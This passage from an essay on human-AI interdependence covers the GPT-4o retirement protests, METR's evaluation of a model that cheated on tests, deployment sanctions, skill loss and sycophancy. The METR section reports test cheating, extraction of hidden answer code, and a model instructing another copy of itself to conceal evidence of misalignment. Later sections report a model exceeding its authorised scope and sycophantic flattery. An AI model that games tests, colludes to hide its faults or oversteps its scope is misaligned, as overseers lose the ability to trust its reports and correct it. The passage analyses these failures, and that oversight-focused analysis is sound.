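Choice also requires alternatives. OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests spread on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, and did not restore it despite renewed protests.

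*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the first protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around GPT-4o, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they do not represent users in general.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, where people unhappy with a service leave it, and voice, where they stay and complain. ChatGPT's users could easily leave for rival chatbots. But the habits and prompts they had developed for GPT-4o might not work as well with another model, and only OpenAI could supply the partner they wanted to keep.

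Even before GPT-4o's retirement, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model regardless of which one the user had selected, as the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025. Users cannot easily reward the better model if they don't know which one is answering.

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by stating that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates demand, because most users don't pay for ChatGPT and so could not select the older model. But it suggests why the protesters had little leverage, since OpenAI could lose all of them and keep almost all its users.

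The protesters' distress at losing GPT-4o does not prove that it was a good partner, and the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o had a reputation for sycophancy, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting partly because its replacement seemed cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Other users valued the same behaviour as support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the online discussions it examined, but also found users who relied on ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy.

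### Monitoring a model that cheats on its tests

Users cannot check most of what an AI does, so specialists do much of the monitoring. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

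| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same results could therefore put its time horizon below, at or above 50 hours.

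METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of what Sol could do. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

In one respect, a legume can reward useful partners more easily than an AI developer can, because the nitrogen a nodule delivers is the benefit itself and rhizobia cannot fake it. A model can raise its test score, which is only a sign of useful work, without doing the work. If developers rewarded the score alone, they would favour models that cheat.

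METR was somewhat reassured that these faults were easy to discover. OpenAI had avoided penalising what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, because such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. The company had also monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about incidents, including some in which Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

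If later models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose that before any tests, a model has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 40% chance of being misaligned and bad at hiding it, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and good at hiding it. Suppose aligned models and good hiders pass the tests 90% of the time, and bad hiders pass 5% of the time. A pass is then good news overall, because it lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 50% to about 20%, but it also raises the chance that the model is a good hider from 10% to about 16%.

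In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks evaluators to consider whether training might have suppressed the evidence they are looking for. It says answering this question requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

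### Withdrawn and delayed models as sanctions

The nearest equivalent to a legume's sanction on failing rhizobia is a developer's decision to withdraw an AI model or not to release it.

OpenAI imposed such a sanction in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model's answers overly flattering. The sanction was precise because it removed the faulty version and left the earlier one in use. The retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 is harder to classify. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who had called the model "insufficiently aligned", but the company's official reasons were that few people still used it and newer models had improved.

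A fault does not always lead to a sanction. Sol had cheated at a record rate, but it still went into wide use. OpenAI launched it as its flagship model on 9 July 2026, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). This was 13 days after METR reported the cheating. METR had not objected to a release, and it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up expected sales before any customer had come to harm.

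The company bears most of the direct loss in such cases. A shelved model's successors may come from the same data, code and training methods. If those methods produced the fault, shelving one model is like shutting down one nodule while the same strain infects the next root. The sanction then works only if the loss leads the company to change how it trains models. Threatening the model itself could be counterproductive because, as Mohseni's analysis of concealment suggests, a model that acted to stay in operation would have a reason to hide its faults.

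Competition can weaken a company's reasons for restraint. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion more by releasing a model now than by releasing it after further work, but an early release has a 10% chance of causing an accident. If an accident would cost the company $10 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion, so it gains by releasing early. If the law also made the company pay for harm to outsiders, bringing the total to $30 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion and it would do better to wait. But if a rival would take another $2 billion of business during the delay, early release would again be more profitable.

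Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, addressed this problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two require rivals or governments to act as well.

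Embedded evaluators could solve part of METR's problem with access, and they fit Mohseni's advice to draw monitors from outside the population they check. But a sanction also requires someone to stop or delay a model when the evaluators find a serious fault. If the company still makes that decision, it will do so under the same competitive pressure as before.

### What AI still needs from people

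Mutual dependence can protect people if harming them would cut AI off from something it needs. People still design and manufacture its chips, generate its electricity, repair its data centres, choose research goals and write some of its code. Of these inputs, developers have published the clearest figures for code and research.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In September, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it.

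These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model they describe and acknowledged using its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. Claude's share of the code is also not a measure of its share of the work, since an engineer might spend a week deciding what a program should do and then let Claude write all of it in an hour.

Even if the figures were accurate, they would not mean that AI is 80% independent in Mohseni's sense. AI cannot run without chips and electricity, whatever share of code it writes.

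An AI's independence from people also depends on the period considered. It might seem almost independent over an afternoon but still depend heavily on them over a decade. If a tenth of a data centre's working machines failed each year and nobody repaired or replaced them, the centre would keep 90% of its capacity after one year but only about 35% after ten.

This long-term dependence is probably the strongest stabilising condition at present, but it does not give everyone leverage. A chip manufacturer or a power company can withhold something that AI developers would struggle to replace, while one ChatGPT user among hundreds of millions cannot. Mohseni's example of an elite that controls computing involves the same inequality.

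Some kinds of dependence may also end sooner than others. Anthropic's figures suggest the need for people in coding and research can shrink within months. Chip factories and power grids take years to build, so the need for people there may last longer.

### What people lose by relying on AI

People can come to depend on AI by losing skills that it replaces. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI helped the doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at examinations that the doctors did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

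The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so some other change, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed. The study also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill after a period without AI.

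Randomised trials give clearer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam.

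Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who mainly had it write the code.

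AI can also improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared physics lessons at Harvard with an AI tutor that teachers had designed to guide students step by step. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that the danger lies in delegating work to AI without any structure, not in a change of skills as such. They offer no data of their own, but these trials fit their argument. The Turkish trial is close to a direct test, because both chatbots used the same underlying model and only the one that gave answers freely harmed learning.

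Losing a skill resembles gene loss in an endosymbiont such as *Buchnera* in that a partner has made an ability unnecessary. But a doctor loses practice within one lifetime, can usually regain it, and does not pass the loss on to children.

The acacias in Kenya are a closer comparison. When browsing stopped, individual trees grew fewer swollen thorns for their ants without any genetic change, and the loss may be reversible.

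A profession can lose a skill more permanently than a person can, because beginners learn from experts. Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors who can do an examination without AI. Each year 4% of them retire, and only half of their replacements learn to work unaided. After 20 years about 720 doctors would still have the skill, and the number would keep falling towards 500, even if no doctor forgot the skill. If at some point nobody could teach it, people would have to rediscover it from books and recordings, which would be hard but much easier than regaining lost genes.

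Skill loss can also weaken the other stabilising conditions, which might keep dependence on AI beneficial. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is less able to notice when the AI misses one. A programmer who never learned how a set of tools works will struggle to judge code that uses it. People who become worse at checking AI also become worse at choosing between systems and at deciding when to impose a sanction.

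### Whether a model's copying depends on its users' welfare

Nothing ties a chatbot to its users as closely as vertical transmission ties a symbiont to its host. A company runs more copies of a model when it expects enough demand or revenue to justify them. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If one of them came to harm and stopped using it, ChatGPT would lose about a billionth of its users. Rainey imagined a copying rule that would tie an AI's future to one family's success, but no such rule exists.

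Users' welfare can still affect which models spread if it changes what people use or pay for. But the evidence on sycophancy suggests that people may return more often to models that don't serve their welfare. If people said they were 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot, and its use and number of copies grew by 13% each round, it would go from half of the total to 77% after ten rounds against a less sycophantic model. This calculation takes people's stated intentions literally, and developers may not copy models in proportion to their use. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models suggests that sycophantic models have not taken over in this way.

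Users' approval can affect models more directly through training. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably already made models more sycophantic. Later models then inherit a tendency to give the kinds of answers past users approved of, whether or not those answers were good for the users.

GPT-4o's history shows how much depends on the developer. OpenAI said that complaints about the model's removal had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The traits that users liked could therefore spread to new models while GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company soon retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March 2026, although software developers could still use the retired models through a separate service.

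### Present systems and far more capable ones

All these experiments involved AI systems that their developers could alter, replace or switch off. A far more capable system might behave differently because it would have other options. The two interdependent strains of *E. coli* coexisted until stress favoured mutants that no longer needed a partner. Observing the strains only in good conditions would not have revealed this outcome.

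Another limitation is that the studies were short. The longest experiment on sycophancy lasted three weeks, and the colonoscopy study covered six months. Bedwell and colleagues found rhizobia that were less beneficial to clover in Michigan plots that had received fertiliser for 33 years (1989 to 2022). A short study of people and AI could miss a similar decline, particularly if it affected how beginners learn.

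Greater capability could also weaken several safeguards at once. An AI that does more of its own research and maintenance depends less on people, and one that understands its tests better is harder to monitor. A developer can withdraw a model only while the developer controls every copy. If partnerships with AI have a tipping point like the one in Jäger and colleagues' model, people could learn little about what happens above it from years of satisfactory experience below it.
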